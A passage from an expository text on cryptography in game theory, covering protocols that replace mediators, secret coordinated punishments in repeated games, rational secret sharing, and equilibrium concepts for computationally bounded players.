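| **2** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
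| **3** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose Out, which gives each of them 3. A mediator can raise this to 3.3 by drawing (1, 1) with probability 35 per cent, (1, 2) with 40 per cent, (2, 2) with 10 per cent, and (2, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3) with 5 per cent each. But when Alice is advised to play 2, Bob is twice as likely to play 2 as 3, so she expects (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 8/3, which is less than she gets in the Nash equilibrium. No other plan avoids this. If Bob were any more likely to play 2, she would switch to 1, and if the mediator never advised her to play 2, the players would successively abandon the other advice until only Out was left.

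Suppose that Alice and Bob replace the mediator with a protocol and her advice is 2. She would prefer the payoff of 3 that she gets when both choose Out, and she can bring this about by sending Bob a full record of what she knows, including her advice. She then has no secrets left, so their moves can no longer be correlated in a way that he cannot see, and the only stable continuation is the Nash equilibrium, in which both choose Out. Bob could threaten to answer such a message by mixing his first three actions in proportions that hold her to a payoff of 2, but the threat is empty. Her best reply would be Out, which would leave him with 2 as well, when he could have had 3 by choosing Out himself.

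Letting Alice learn her advice last does not help, nor does letting both players learn theirs bit by bit, because she can send the message after both have learned everything.

The exact theorem is that a conversation can achieve given payoffs without empty threats only if some correlated equilibrium with the same payoffs never gives a player advice that leaves him worse off than his worst Nash equilibrium. When this condition holds and oblivious transfer is possible, the players can replace the mediator without empty threats. Chicken meets the condition, since the worst advice is worth 5/2 and the worst Nash equilibrium is worth 1. But for every number of actions above three, there is a game in which a mediator can offer payoffs beyond any mixture of Nash equilibria, yet no correlated equilibrium with those payoffs meets the condition.

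A different model of conversation might remove the limit, though stronger cryptography would not. The proof assumes that a player can speak after hearing his advice, as people usually can. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether a realistic model could rule out such disclosures.

### Advice that players cannot read

In 2014 Pavel Hubáček and Sunoo Park used encryption to hide advice from the player who receives it. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 1/2 each for a draw, the players would like to draw every time. But a player who knew that both had been advised to play rock would play paper instead. No correlated equilibrium gives both players more than 1/6.

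Suppose the players' computers jointly select one of the three draws at random and give each player his move in encrypted form. He can submit it unread, which gives him 1/2, or choose a move of his own, which is equally likely to win, lose or draw and gives him 1/6 on average. Because neither player can read his encrypted move, both submit them and triple their payoffs. However, the game must accept encrypted moves, so someone has to decrypt them and carry them out. This is a smaller job than the mediator's because it does not involve choosing the moves, but it still requires more than conversation between the players.

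Hubáček and Yeo (2026), in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, also supplement conversation, using a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), but they give up secrecy. The players put up collateral with the contract, which publicly draws an outcome from any chosen distribution over the Pareto optimal ones, those that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other. In Chicken it could select (C, C) every time, for 4 each. A player would gain 1 by daring, so a deposit of more than 1 would deter him if he were sure to lose it by daring.

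## Secret coordination and punishment among three or more players

Codes can also make punishments harsher. The folk theorem relies on a threat to hold any deviator to his minimax value. In a two-player game, one player carries out this threat alone. When two players punish a third, they can often do more harm by randomizing together, as long as the target cannot see the result in advance.

### Two punishers and one coin

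Suppose two punishers each choose 0 or 1 while their target chooses A or B. The table gives the target's payoff.

| Punishers' choices | Target chooses A | Target chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the punishers toss separate fair coins, each of the target's choices fails a quarter of the time, so the target averages 3/4. Biased coins do not help the punishers. If one punisher plays 0 with probability p and the other with probability q, A fails with probability pq and B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so they cannot both exceed 1/4. The target's minimax value is therefore 3/4.

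If the punishers share one coin, and both play 0 after heads and 1 after tails, either of the target's choices fails half the time and he averages 1/2, which is his correlated minimax value. They cannot push him lower, because the chances of "both 0" and "both 1" add up to at most 1, so one of his two choices fails at most half the time. The coin has to be secret, because a target who saw it first would get 1 in every round, and one who could guess it 60 per cent of the time would average 0.6.

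In a repeated game, the gap between 1/2 and 3/4 affects which agreements are stable. Suppose the three players follow a cycle that gives the target 0.6 per round. If the other two can only toss separate coins, he will abandon the cycle, because he can secure 3/4 by deviating. If they can share a secret coin, he can expect only 1/2 per round in the long run after deviating, so he will keep to the cycle if he is patient.

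The benefit of coordination varies widely between games. Here the shared coin doubles the punishers' chance of success, from 1/4 to 1/2. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) reports experiments on randomly generated three-player games in which, once players had many actions, a team that could coordinate did only about 15 per cent better on average than one that could not. In one class of games, Bertrand oligopolies, where firms compete on price, coordination seemed to matter increasingly as actions were added.

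### Agreeing on a secret in public

Punishers can build a shared secret without codes if the target does not see everything they see. In *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Gossner and Tomala (2007) worked out how well a team can do in a class of such games. The team faces a trade-off because the moves that generate the most useful secrets for later rounds may not be the best ones now. Differences in memory can also hide coordination, as in three-player matching pennies.

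If the target sees every move and message, and all the players have unlimited computing power, the punishers are stuck with separate coins.

The economist Olivier Gossner removed this obstacle by limiting the players' computing power. In *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players* (1998), he modelled them as polynomial-time Turing machines that can talk in public. He assumed that a trapdoor function exists, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret piece of information. He then proved a folk theorem with the correlated minimax value in place of the ordinary one, so the target's average in the game above can be as low as 1/2.

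Gossner's *Sharing a long secret in a few public words* (2000) removed the need for conversation as well. According to Halpern and colleagues, who later used a similar strategy, the players reach the same payoffs by passing messages through their moves in the game. Both results are for three players who do not discount future payoffs, and Gossner claimed that neither result holds with discounting.

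In *A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication*, Vartiainen (2009) uses a small penalty for complexity instead of trapdoor functions, because the existence of trapdoor functions is hard and perhaps impossible to verify. In his game, Alice and Bob each win a prize if they choose the same action and Eve chooses a different one, and Eve wins a prize if all three match. Alice and Bob arrange n² actions in a square. Alice publicly announces a random row, Bob publicly announces a random column, and both play the action where the two meet. Alice knows her row in advance, so she only has to prepare for n columns. Bob likewise only has to prepare for n rows, but Eve has to prepare for all n² combinations.

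Let each prize be worth 1, let n be 200, and let preparing for each contingency cost 0.0001. Alice and Bob each incur a cost of 0.02. For Eve, each contingency adds a 1 in 40,000 chance of winning, which is worth only 0.000025, so she prepares for none. If contingencies cost nothing, she would prepare for all of them and the secret would be worthless. As in Rubinstein's model, a tiny cost has a large effect. But the advantage of preparing for n contingencies rather than n² is modest compared with what public-key encryption offers, and it depends on Eve having the same cost per contingency as Alice and Bob.

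### The kibitzer

The folk theorem yields a fast method for finding an equilibrium when two patient players repeat a game. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that the method does not extend to three players.

The punishers may be unable to work out the punishment. One example is a game played on a network of n points, some of them linked. Each punisher names a point and one of three colours, and the target picks one punisher and guesses which point that punisher named. The target gets 1 if he guesses right, or if the punishers name the same point in different colours or linked points in the same colour. Otherwise he gets 0.

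If three colours are enough to give every two linked points different colours, the punishers can agree on such a colouring, name random points in the agreed colours, and hold the target's payoff to 1/n. Otherwise, the target can secure at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Calculating the minimax value accurately would therefore show whether three colours are enough, which is an NP-hard problem.

If the punishers share a secret coin, they don't need to solve the puzzle. They can both name the same random point in the same colour, so their answers never conflict and the target gets 1/n on any network. In general, a linear program finds the best coordinated punishment quickly, while the best independent punishment can be hard to find even with three players.

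Borgs and colleagues used a second construction to rule out any easy way of finding an equilibrium, including methods that avoid the minimax values. They take any one-round game and add a player called the kibitzer, after the onlooker who offers unwanted advice at cards. The kibitzer picks one of the original players and names an action for him. If that player would have done better with it, he pays the kibitzer the difference, and if he would have done worse, the kibitzer pays him the difference. There are no other payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can name D for one of them and collect 4 − 3 = 1, but if both defect, no suggestion earns him anything.

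Now let these players repeat the enlarged game forever.

1. Everyone can make sure of averaging at least 0 in each round. An original player does it by playing a best reply to the other original players. The kibitzer does it by always picking player 1 and naming actions with the same probabilities with which player 1 chooses them.
2. All payments are between players, so the payoffs add up to 0. In equilibrium everyone must therefore average exactly 0.
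3. Suppose that in some round the original players were not playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The kibitzer could name the profitable alternative in that round and copy player 1 ever after. He would average more than 0, which equilibrium rules out.

In every round that play reaches, the original players must be playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so they gain nothing from repetition. A fast method for finding equilibria in three-player repeated games would therefore also find them in two-player one-round games, which is PPAD-hard. In general, finding an equilibrium in a repeated game is as hard as finding one in a one-round game with one fewer player. Borgs and colleagues published the result in a journal in 2010.

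The folk theorem is about payoffs above the minimax values, and the kibitzer's game has none. Borgs and colleagues reply to this objection that each player could also be given the option of slightly reducing everyone else's payoff without reducing his own. This lowers the minimax values, so the game then has payoffs above them, and it hardly changes the analysis.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium does not help either. If machines form one, anybody can simulate their play for about 1/(1 − δ) rounds (100 rounds if δ is 0.99), with the kibitzer always making his best suggestion, and check each round to see whether the original players are close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. At least half of such simulations find a round in which they are.

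Borgs and colleagues also conclude that if no fast method finds equilibria of these games, then no fast, general-purpose learning rule can always be a best reply to itself when three or more players use it.

### Keys and seeds sent through the moves

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern and colleagues accept this proof but dispute its implications. Their fast method for finding approximate equilibria works for any fixed number of players. It relies on private notes that the players keep between rounds, and the equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by polynomial-time machines.

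Two players who share a secret coin can resist the kibitzer by playing a correlated equilibrium of the original game, so they don't need a Nash equilibrium. None of the kibitzer's suggestions earns anything on average against a correlated equilibrium, and a linear program finds one quickly.

The strategy has three phases:

1. **The cycle.** The players compute a correlated equilibrium of the stage game and turn it into a fixed cycle with almost the same average payoffs. In Chicken, the mediator's plan becomes (C, C), (C, D), (D, C), for 10/3 each. Everyone knows what comes next, so a player would often gain by deviating if nobody punished him.
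2. **The exchange of keys.** After a deviation, each of the other players draws a private key and a matching public key. He announces the public key through his moves, one binary digit per round, by treating some of his actions as 0 and the rest as 1. One punisher then draws a random string, the seed, encrypts it separately for each of his fellow punishers, and sends it in the same way.
3. **The punishment.** The punishers use the seed as a common source of randomness and play the coordinated punishment forever.

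The last phase needs a pseudorandom function. Anyone who knows the seed can quickly compute the function's value for any input. Someone who does not know it can look up as many values as he has time for and still cannot tell them from random ones. The pseudorandom generator in the tennis example stretched a seed into one long string, whereas here the punishers can compute the value for round t directly. In the game of A and B, both play the first bit of that value in round t. Seeing every past move does not help the target guess the next one. Public-key encryption is the only assumption needed, because its existence implies that pseudorandom functions exist.

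Exchanging keys takes time, and the deviator may do well while it lasts. Suppose a key and an encrypted seed each take 2,000 digits. The deviator might then get as much as 1 per round for 4,000 rounds before his average drops to 1/2. He is sure to prefer a cycle worth 0.6 only if his discount factor is at least about 0.999944. Halpern and colleagues' general theorem likewise requires more patience in larger games. It also allows a small gain from deviating, which the players can make as small as one over any chosen polynomial.

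Players encrypt nothing unless someone deviates. If each state of memory reduced a player's payoff, as in Rubinstein's model, the player would therefore drop the states needed for encryption, and the threat of punishment would disappear. Halpern and colleagues limit their players' time and memory but do not reduce payoffs for using them.

### Why the deviator gains almost nothing

The proof compares the real punishment with two imaginary ones, and changes one ingredient at a time.

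- In the safest version, the encrypted messages contain only zeros, and the punishers get true random numbers from a source that the deviator cannot see. He then gets his correlated minimax value. (He may get a tiny amount more, because coin tosses cannot produce a probability such as 1/3 exactly.)
- Next, the messages still contain zeros, but the punishers replace the true random numbers with a pseudorandom function. If the deviator now earned noticeably more, his machine would provide a test for pseudorandomness. One could simulate the punishment many times, average his winnings, and conclude from a high average that the numbers were not truly random. No polynomial-time test can do this.
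- In the real version, the messages contain the seed. If this raised the deviator's earnings noticeably, one could use his machine to tell encrypted seeds from encrypted zeros, which would break the code.

The contradiction requires the simulations to be feasible. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof uses 10,000n simulated punishments to detect a gain of 0.01, where n is the security parameter. Each simulation can stop after about n/(1 − δ) rounds, because discounting makes later payoffs negligible. The whole test therefore runs in polynomial time if 1/(1 − δ) is at most polynomial in n.

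The deviator's advantage in the punishment phase is therefore negligible, and he can earn little during the key exchange if he is patient enough. Halpern and colleagues extend the result to games with many players in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. The extension works because the punishers then need to coordinate only a few players' moves.

### Punishments that the players would carry out

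Permanent punishment can be an empty threat. In a stronger version of the theorem, the players punish for a limited time and then resume the cycle where they left it. Nobody punishes a player for failing to punish. Such a player gains something in each round until the cycle resumes, but if he is patient, he gives those rounds so little weight that his total gain stays below the tolerated amount.

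This is "not empty" only in a weak sense, since a punisher may well prefer to shirk, though not by much. The punishment can also be very long. In the proof, it lasts about 51 million rounds when the security parameter is 128, the tolerance is 0.01, the highest payoff is 1 above the deviator's correlated minimax value and there are 4,000 rounds of messages. A player who deviated every time the cycle resumed would then average less than 0.0001 above that value.

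Ruling out empty threats creates a problem specific to cryptography. The players' machines must be close to best replies after every possible history, including those in which the punishers have already announced their public keys. For any public key, there exists a machine with the matching private key built in. There may be no practical way to find that machine, but equilibrium requires a player's machine to do nearly as well as any polynomial-time machine, including those he could not find. With the private key, the deviator can read the seed and predict every move of his punishers. The weaker version avoids this problem because a player chooses his machine before anyone draws a key, so a built-in key would be correct only by luck.

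Halpern and colleagues address this by changing keys often, which is ordinary practice. Each new deviation from the cycle leads to new keys and a new seed, so a machine with a built-in key can exploit only the current punishment, and the key is useless once the cycle resumes. The machine gains a bounded amount per round for a limited number of rounds, which again matters little to a patient player.

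Each machine's memory is private, and a machine that deviates may have overwritten its notes. Halpern and colleagues therefore require the strategies to be nearly optimal whatever is in anyone's memory. For example, a punisher that no longer has the seed plays a fixed default action until the punishment is over. Game theorists usually handle such hidden information by specifying what each player believes about it, and critics ask where those beliefs come from. Here the strategies have to work for every possible belief.

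There is also no best deviation to check, since for any polynomial-time machine a slightly slower one may do slightly better. The proof instead shows how to rebuild any deviating machine so that, after its first deviation, it deviates every time the cycle resumes. The rebuilt machine gets at least as high a payoff and is only polynomially larger and slower. Its payoff is easy to bound because it alternates between short periods of messages and long punishments.

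### Which deviations and what memory to allow

Both theorems are correct and cover approximate equilibria with discounting, but they differ in what a player may do. Borgs and colleagues require the equilibrium machines to run in polynomial time but test them against every possible deviation, including those that are infeasible to compute. Their machines also see only the public history, so a punisher that draws a private key in one round no longer has it in the next.

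The limit on deviators' computing time matters more than the players' private memory. Halpern and colleagues note that if deviators had unlimited time, this memory would make no real difference, because they could reconstruct its contents.

Halpern and colleagues argue that the speed of finding an equilibrium matters partly because real players have limited computers, so it is odd to assume that deviators have unlimited ones. This is persuasive when the players are much alike, such as firms with similar machines. Borgs and colleagues' standard is safer for a player whose opponent might have a far faster computer or know how to break the code. The choice between the two standards would hardly matter if PPAD problems turned out to be easy, because the players could then compute a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and repeat it forever, without threats or codes. However, this would not give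 them the wider range of payoffs that secret punishment makes possible.

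## Secret sharing among selfish parties and the meaning of equilibrium when codes can be broken

Two rival companies have paid for a survey of the seabed, and the surveyor has split the location of an ore deposit into two numbers, one for each company. Each number is useless on its own, but together they give the location. A company gets 10 if it alone learns the location, 5 if both learn it, and 0 if it never learns it. Both companies would gain from exchanging numbers, but neither has an obvious reason to send its own.

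In 1979 Adi Shamir published the best-known way to split a secret into numbers called shares. If any two of three people should be able to recover the secret, a dealer picks a random straight line whose height at 0 is the secret, and tells each person the line's height at a different point. All numbers are remainders after division by a prime. With a prime of 11 and a secret of 5, the line 5 + 3x gives shares of 8, 0 and 3 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The first two people can subtract their shares to find the slope, 0 − 8 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11, and then the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. A single share fits every possible secret equally well, so even unlimited computing power does not help its holder. To require more than two people, the dealer uses a polynomial of higher degree.

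### Why nobody sends a share

Suppose the holders send their shares simultaneously. What a player learns in that round depends on what the others send, and his own message can only help them. Halpern and Teague proved in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004) that selfish players therefore cannot recover the secret by any procedure with a fixed running time. Nobody sends anything useful in the last round. A player might send something earlier in the hope of a later reward, but the last round offers none, so nobody sends anything useful in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

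Halpern and Teague compare this to backward induction in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, but their proof is more delicate. If any two of three shares are enough to recover the secret and everyone sends, a player who withholds his share gains nothing, because the other two still learn the secret. Sending is then a Nash equilibrium, but withholding is never worse and is sometimes better. The proof removes strategies that are dominated in this way, one layer at a time, and has to show at each step that enough strategies remain for the next comparison to work.

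Their remedy is to make the number of rounds random. With three players who need all three shares, it works like this:

1. Each player secretly tosses a coin that lands heads a third of the time. By passing disguised versions of their results to one another, the players find out whether the number of heads is odd, and nothing else.
2. If it is odd, every player with heads sends his share to the others.
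3. If all three send, everyone learns the secret. If only one does, his share is useless alone, and the players start again with fresh shares of the same secret.
4. If the number of heads is odd but no shares or exactly two arrive, somebody has cheated, and the honest players stop for good.

If a player has heads and knows that the number of heads is odd, the other two have tossed either both heads or both tails. These outcomes have prior probabilities of 1/9 and 4/9, so the chance that both tossed heads is one in five. If he withholds his share, he learns the secret alone one time in five and otherwise never learns it, for an average payoff of 2. Sending it is worth 5, because he will learn the secret sooner or later. The protocol is slow, since all three coins land heads once in 27 attempts on average and each attempt takes four rounds of messages.

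### The two companies

Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, found a procedure that works for two players, which Halpern and Teague had thought impossible. It is also simpler than Halpern and Teague's when there are more players. In each round the dealer hands out fresh shares. With probability β they are shares of the true secret, and otherwise of a dummy value that both players will recognise once they combine their shares. Neither player can tell from a single share which it is. The players send their shares simultaneously. After a dummy they go on to the next round, but if either withholds a share, the other never sends one again.

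A company that withholds its share learns the location alone if the round is real, and otherwise never learns it. Its average payoff is 10β, compared with 5 for following the procedure, so β can be at most 1/2. With β at 0.4, cheating yields 4 on average and the exchange takes an average of two and a half rounds. The threat of never learning the location works because the future looks the same in every round, so there is no last round from which to reason backwards.

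The limit on β depends on the payoffs. If learning the location alone were worth 500 instead of 10, β could be at most 1/100, and the exchange would take at least 100 rounds on average. The limit is also lower when the secret is easy to guess. If the secret is a single bit and both players guess when the exchange breaks down, a player who cheats gets an average of 7.5 in a real round and 3.75 in a dummy round, so β can be at most 1/3.

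The dealer therefore has to know roughly how much the players value an advantage, which they may not want to tell him. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* shows that every procedure in the basic setting needs this information.

Simultaneous sending is also hard to arrange over an ordinary network, where whoever sends second can read the first message and then stay silent. In 2010, Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache removed the need for it in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*. In their procedure, the dummies look like real secrets, and the players learn that a round was real only in the next one. The second sender must therefore decide whether to reply before he knows if the value he has just computed is the secret.

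A few honest participants can make the problem much easier. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a two-round procedure in which everyone learns the secret with high probability, provided that a small minority of a large group follows the rules regardless of self-interest.

### How codes bring back the last round

Gordon and Katz also showed how the players can manage without a dealer in every round. They then have to protect the secret with cryptography, and this creates a last round after all. A player who tried one key per round would get through every 128-bit key in about 3 × 10³⁸ rounds. He would then know the secret whatever the others did, so nobody would have a reason to keep sending, and backward induction could start from there.

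Kol and Naor (2008), in *Cryptography and Game Theory: Designing Protocols for Exchanging Information*, pointed out that all earlier cryptographic solutions had this flaw, and avoided it by constructing procedures that players still want to follow after any number of rounds. In a companion paper, *Games For Exchanging Information*, they proved that procedures with shares of bounded size cannot have some of the most desirable properties, and gave a scheme whose shares have no maximum size but are finite on average.

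Anyone is unlikely to refuse to cooperate today because of what might happen in round 10³⁸. When β is 1/2, the chance that an exchange lasts even 100 rounds is about one in 10³⁰. But the usual definition of Nash equilibrium makes no allowance for events that are too unlikely to matter, so theorists who use codes need a different definition.

### A guessing game

The difficulty arises even in a simple game. Alice chooses heads or tails and sends Bob her encrypted choice. Bob guesses, and Alice then reveals the key so he can check. Bob wins 1 from Alice if he is right and loses 1 to her if he is wrong. If Alice used a sealed envelope instead of a code, both would choose at random and average 0.

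With a code, Bob can test some keys before he guesses. If the key has 128 bits, a computer that tests a billion keys a second for a year has about one chance in 10²² of finding it, so Bob's average payoff rises from 0 to about 10⁻²². In two years it would rise twice as much. Since a machine that runs slightly longer always does slightly better, no polynomial-time machine is a best reply, and honest play is not an exact equilibrium.

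In their replacement for a mediator, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin dealt with this by ignoring negligible gains. By that standard, honest play is an equilibrium of the guessing game. The definition is easy to use and close to what cryptographers mean by security, but it assumes that a negligible probability implies a negligible gain. It also applies only to a strategy as a whole, so a player may rely on empty threats.

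*Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) shows the first weakness with a variant in which Alice chooses n bits instead of one, and Bob's prize doubles with every bit he guesses correctly, up to 2ⁿ. With an envelope, every guess is worth (3/2)ⁿ on average, so choosing at random is an equilibrium. If Alice instead uses a code whose key also has n bits, Bob can test a single key. The test succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ and then wins him 2ⁿ points. This adds almost a whole point to his average, and the gain does not shrink as the key gets longer.

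Most theorists avoid this problem by allowing only games whose payoffs stay within fixed limits. That seems a mild restriction in practice, because people who choose a key usually know roughly what is at stake and can make the key long enough that an attack is not worth trying. It becomes a real restriction when the payoffs depend on the length of the key.

### Empty threats and sealed envelopes

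In the guessing game, the usual way of ruling out empty threats would require Bob to make a best reply to every encrypted message Alice could send. For each message, some machine has the right answer built in, so no strategy that Bob could find would meet this requirement. Built-in keys complicated secret punishments in the same way.

Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen concluded that this requirement is too strong for cryptographic protocols. Their alternative, threat-free equilibrium, is a Nash equilibrium up to negligible gains in which no empty threat deters a player from deviating. Honest play in the guessing game meets this definition because no player makes a threat. However, Halpern and colleagues note in *Computational Extensive-Form Games* that the definition applies only to two-player games in which the players see every move.

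Halpern, Pass and Seeman treat the coded game as a sequence of games, one for each key length, and ask whether the sequence represents a single finite game played with sealed envelopes instead of codes. For this, the two versions must have the same players, order of moves and payoffs at corresponding endings. Every strategy in the envelope game must have a polynomial-time counterpart in the coded game. Conversely, every polynomial-time strategy in the coded game must produce results that nobody can efficiently tell apart from those of some strategy in the envelope game.

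An encrypted "heads" and an encrypted "tails" are different strings of digits, which a player with unlimited computing power could always tell apart but which look alike to a polynomial-time player. Both strings correspond to the same position in the envelope game, in which Bob holds a sealed envelope without knowing what is inside. The definition tests Bob's strategy at that position rather than after each separate string, so a machine with a built-in answer for one string gains almost nothing, because Alice will almost certainly send a different one.

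The main theorem is that every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game corresponds to an equilibrium of the coded game, in the sense that no player can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. A similar theorem covers sequential equilibrium, a standard refinement that specifies what players believe at each point and requires them to act sensibly on those beliefs. An economist can therefore analyse the game with envelopes and leave a cryptographer to check that the code is an adequate substitute for them.

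This division of labour is useful, but it requires the coded game to be based on a fixed finite game. The game in which Alice chooses n bits is not, because its envelope version also grows with n. Psomas and colleagues also suspect that economists have not adopted definitions of this kind because they are much more complicated than Nash equilibrium.

### Players who choose to forget

Charging for computation gives a different answer to the guessing game. Testing one 128-bit key raises Bob's average by about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even a charge of 10⁻³⁰ per key is enough to stop him from trying. Ignoring negligible gains is then unnecessary. (The charge must not apply to Alice's coin toss, or the game may have no equilibrium at all, like rock-paper-scissors when randomizing costs something.)

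But if using more memory lowers a player's payoff, he may decide to remember less, and this complicates the idea of acting sensibly at every point. In Halpern and Pass's *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, the state of a player's machine determines what he knows at any moment, so by choosing a machine with few states he gives up the ability to tell some situations apart.

The following example is based on theirs. A player chooses between two machines before receiving a number, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The small machine is free and earns 2 after a 0 and 4 after a 1, for an average of 3. The large one earns 3 after a 0 and 4 after a 1, but it costs 0.75 either way, so its average is 2.75. The player should therefore choose the small machine. But if he then receives a 0, he will wish he had the large one, which would give him 2.25 instead of 2.

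Halpern and Pass define two kinds of sequential equilibrium, which disagree about this case. The interim definition lets the player reconsider whenever his machine reaches a new state, and the small machine fails it. The ex ante definition has him plan everything in advance and consider only changes that do not affect his costs in other situations, so the small machine passes. They suggest thinking of states as hardware, which a player cannot buy halfway through a computation. On that view, the ex ante definition is the reasonable one when players are charged for states.

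The two definitions agree if the deduction from a player's payoff depends only on what his machine does in the situation that actually arises, as with running time. If the large machine's 0.75 were deducted only after a 0, its average payoff would be 3.125, and the player would have chosen it from the start.

Any sequential equilibrium of either kind is also a Nash equilibrium. The converse holds for the ex ante kind if every unused state lowers a player's payoff, because players then discard the states they never reach, which leaves no unreached points at which to test their strategies. Rubinstein's players dropped their unused threats for the same reason.

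Forgetting can also sustain an empty threat. Suppose Alice can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If she continues, Bob can accept, which gives both 3, or refuse, which gives both 0. His threat to refuse is empty, since he would rather accept once she has continued. But he could choose a machine that refuses without reading Alice's message. The machine's state then never reflects that she has continued, so Bob never has reason to reconsider, and Alice does best to stop. When computation is free, this pair of strategies satisfies both definitions.

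Penalizing machines for extra states does not necessarily remove the threat. Bob can support it with an even simpler machine that halts without output, provided the rules treat silence as a refusal rather than an acceptance. Halpern and Pass leave open how best to translate an ordinary game into one played by machines, although the choice can affect which equilibria exist.

### Races that no machine can win for long

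All these definitions aim to accept honest play in the guessing game, where extra computing time is worth almost nothing, but in some other games it is worth a great deal. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2018), Halpern, Pass and Reichman give an example in which two polynomial-time players have no equilibrium even if they ignore negligible gains, a result first announced in 2015.

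The players receive the same list of puzzles, and whoever solves more wins. Each puzzle asks for an input that produces a given output of a one-way function, and each is much harder than the one before. Trying every input for puzzle number i takes about nⁱ guesses, where n is the size of the game. If n is 1,000, the first puzzle takes about 1,000 guesses, the second a million, and the third a billion.

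A machine whose running time is at most a fixed power of n can solve only a fixed number of puzzles, with rare exceptions. Some machine whose running time is a higher power of n can solve one more, and it still runs in polynomial time. So whichever pair of machines the players choose, at least one player would rather switch. Switching gains an entire puzzle, so the game has no equilibrium even if players ignore small gains. The proof assumes one-way functions that resist attacks of exponential length, which is stronger than the usual assumption. Without a time limit, both players would solve every puzzle and the game would have an equilibrium.

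Giving every player the same exact limit doesn't guarantee an equilibrium either. In a second example, each player has T steps. They first play matching pennies, then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more wins a bonus. Tossing a coin takes at least one step, so a player who randomizes prints less. The game has no equilibrium for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has none when randomizing lowers a player's payoff.

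Halpern and colleagues see a resemblance to Bitcoin, where "miners" compete to solve cryptographic puzzles for a reward and keep buying more powerful computers. The resemblance is loose, because miners pay for their machines and electricity and could stop buying once another computer costs more than it earns. In the puzzle game, players can use more time without penalty, as long as it stays polynomial.

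### Comparing samples instead of averages

Psomas and colleagues propose a definition meant for economists who know no cryptography. To define a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, they compare what a player would see if he tried each strategy a reasonable number of times, instead of comparing his expected payoffs as in a Nash equilibrium.

Let U be a player's payoff in one play when everyone follows the proposed strategies, and U′ his payoff when he alone deviates. He samples m independent plays of each kind and calculates the two averages, Ūₘ and Ū′ₘ. The strategies are an (m, ε)-pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

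Pr(Ū′ₘ ≥ Ūₘ) − Pr(Ūₘ ≥ Ū′ₘ) ≤ ε.

In words, the deviation must not come out ahead in the comparison noticeably more often than it comes out behind.

Suppose Bob found a trick that let him guess correctly 51 per cent of the time in the one-bit guessing game. Over 100 plays, luck would hide most of the advantage, and the left side of the formula would be about 0.11. Over a million plays, the advantage would almost certainly show, and the left side would be close to 1. If Bob instead spent a year testing keys before each guess, his probability of finding a key would be only about one in 10¹⁶ even over a million plays, so the left side would stay practically at zero.

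The number of samples m must therefore be large enough to reveal ordinary advantages and small enough to miss negligible ones, so the formal definition lets m grow with the security parameter n. For every exponent c there must be a larger exponent d such that, with m = n^d samples, the left side is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. Since m is polynomial in n, events of negligible probability almost never appear in the samples.

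Psomas and colleagues allow only one test for comparing two strategies' payoffs, the comparison of sample averages. They also considered a simpler definition, under which two strategies are equally good if no efficient test can tell their payoffs apart. That definition would distinguish a bet of 1 on a fair coin from a bet of 10, although both are worth 0 on average. In an ordinary game with fixed, bounded payoffs, comparing sample averages agrees with comparing expected payoffs in the long run, and they prove that pseudo-Nash and Nash equilibrium are then the same.

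The two differ when payoffs grow with n. For example, suppose a coin toss pays 0 or 2, and a lottery ticket pays 2²ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise nothing. If n is 40, the ticket is worth about a trillion on average and the coin toss is worth 1. But the ticket will probably never pay in a million tries, so the coin toss is better by this definition. For the same reason, random choice remains a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the game in which Bob's prize doubles with every bit.

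Whether this is an advantage depends on the application. It is reasonable to ignore a tiny chance of a huge prize when describing someone who doesn't bother to attack a good code. But the definition also ignores tiny chances of huge losses. A strategy that earned slightly more in almost every play but led to ruin with negligible probability would count as an improvement, so the definition is a poor guide for, say, a bank or an insurer. The definition also doesn't help with the race to solve puzzles, because a machine that solves one more puzzle wins nearly every time, and any sample would show it.

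### Replacing ideal cryptography with real protocols

The main theorem of *Pseudo-Equilibria* concerns games in which players use an ideal device, such as an envelope that nobody can open early. Suppose a cryptographic protocol securely replaces the device even if any one participant misbehaves. Then every Nash or pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the game with the device becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when the players use the protocol instead. The payoffs must be efficiently computable, but they need not be bounded.

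The proof starts by supposing that some deviation looks better in the real game. Because the protocol is secure, some deviation in the ideal game has results that no efficient test can tell apart from the real ones. Comparing sample averages is an efficient test, so the ideal deviation must look better too, which contradicts the assumption that the players started from an equilibrium. The argument covers only one deviating player at a time, not groups who cheat together.

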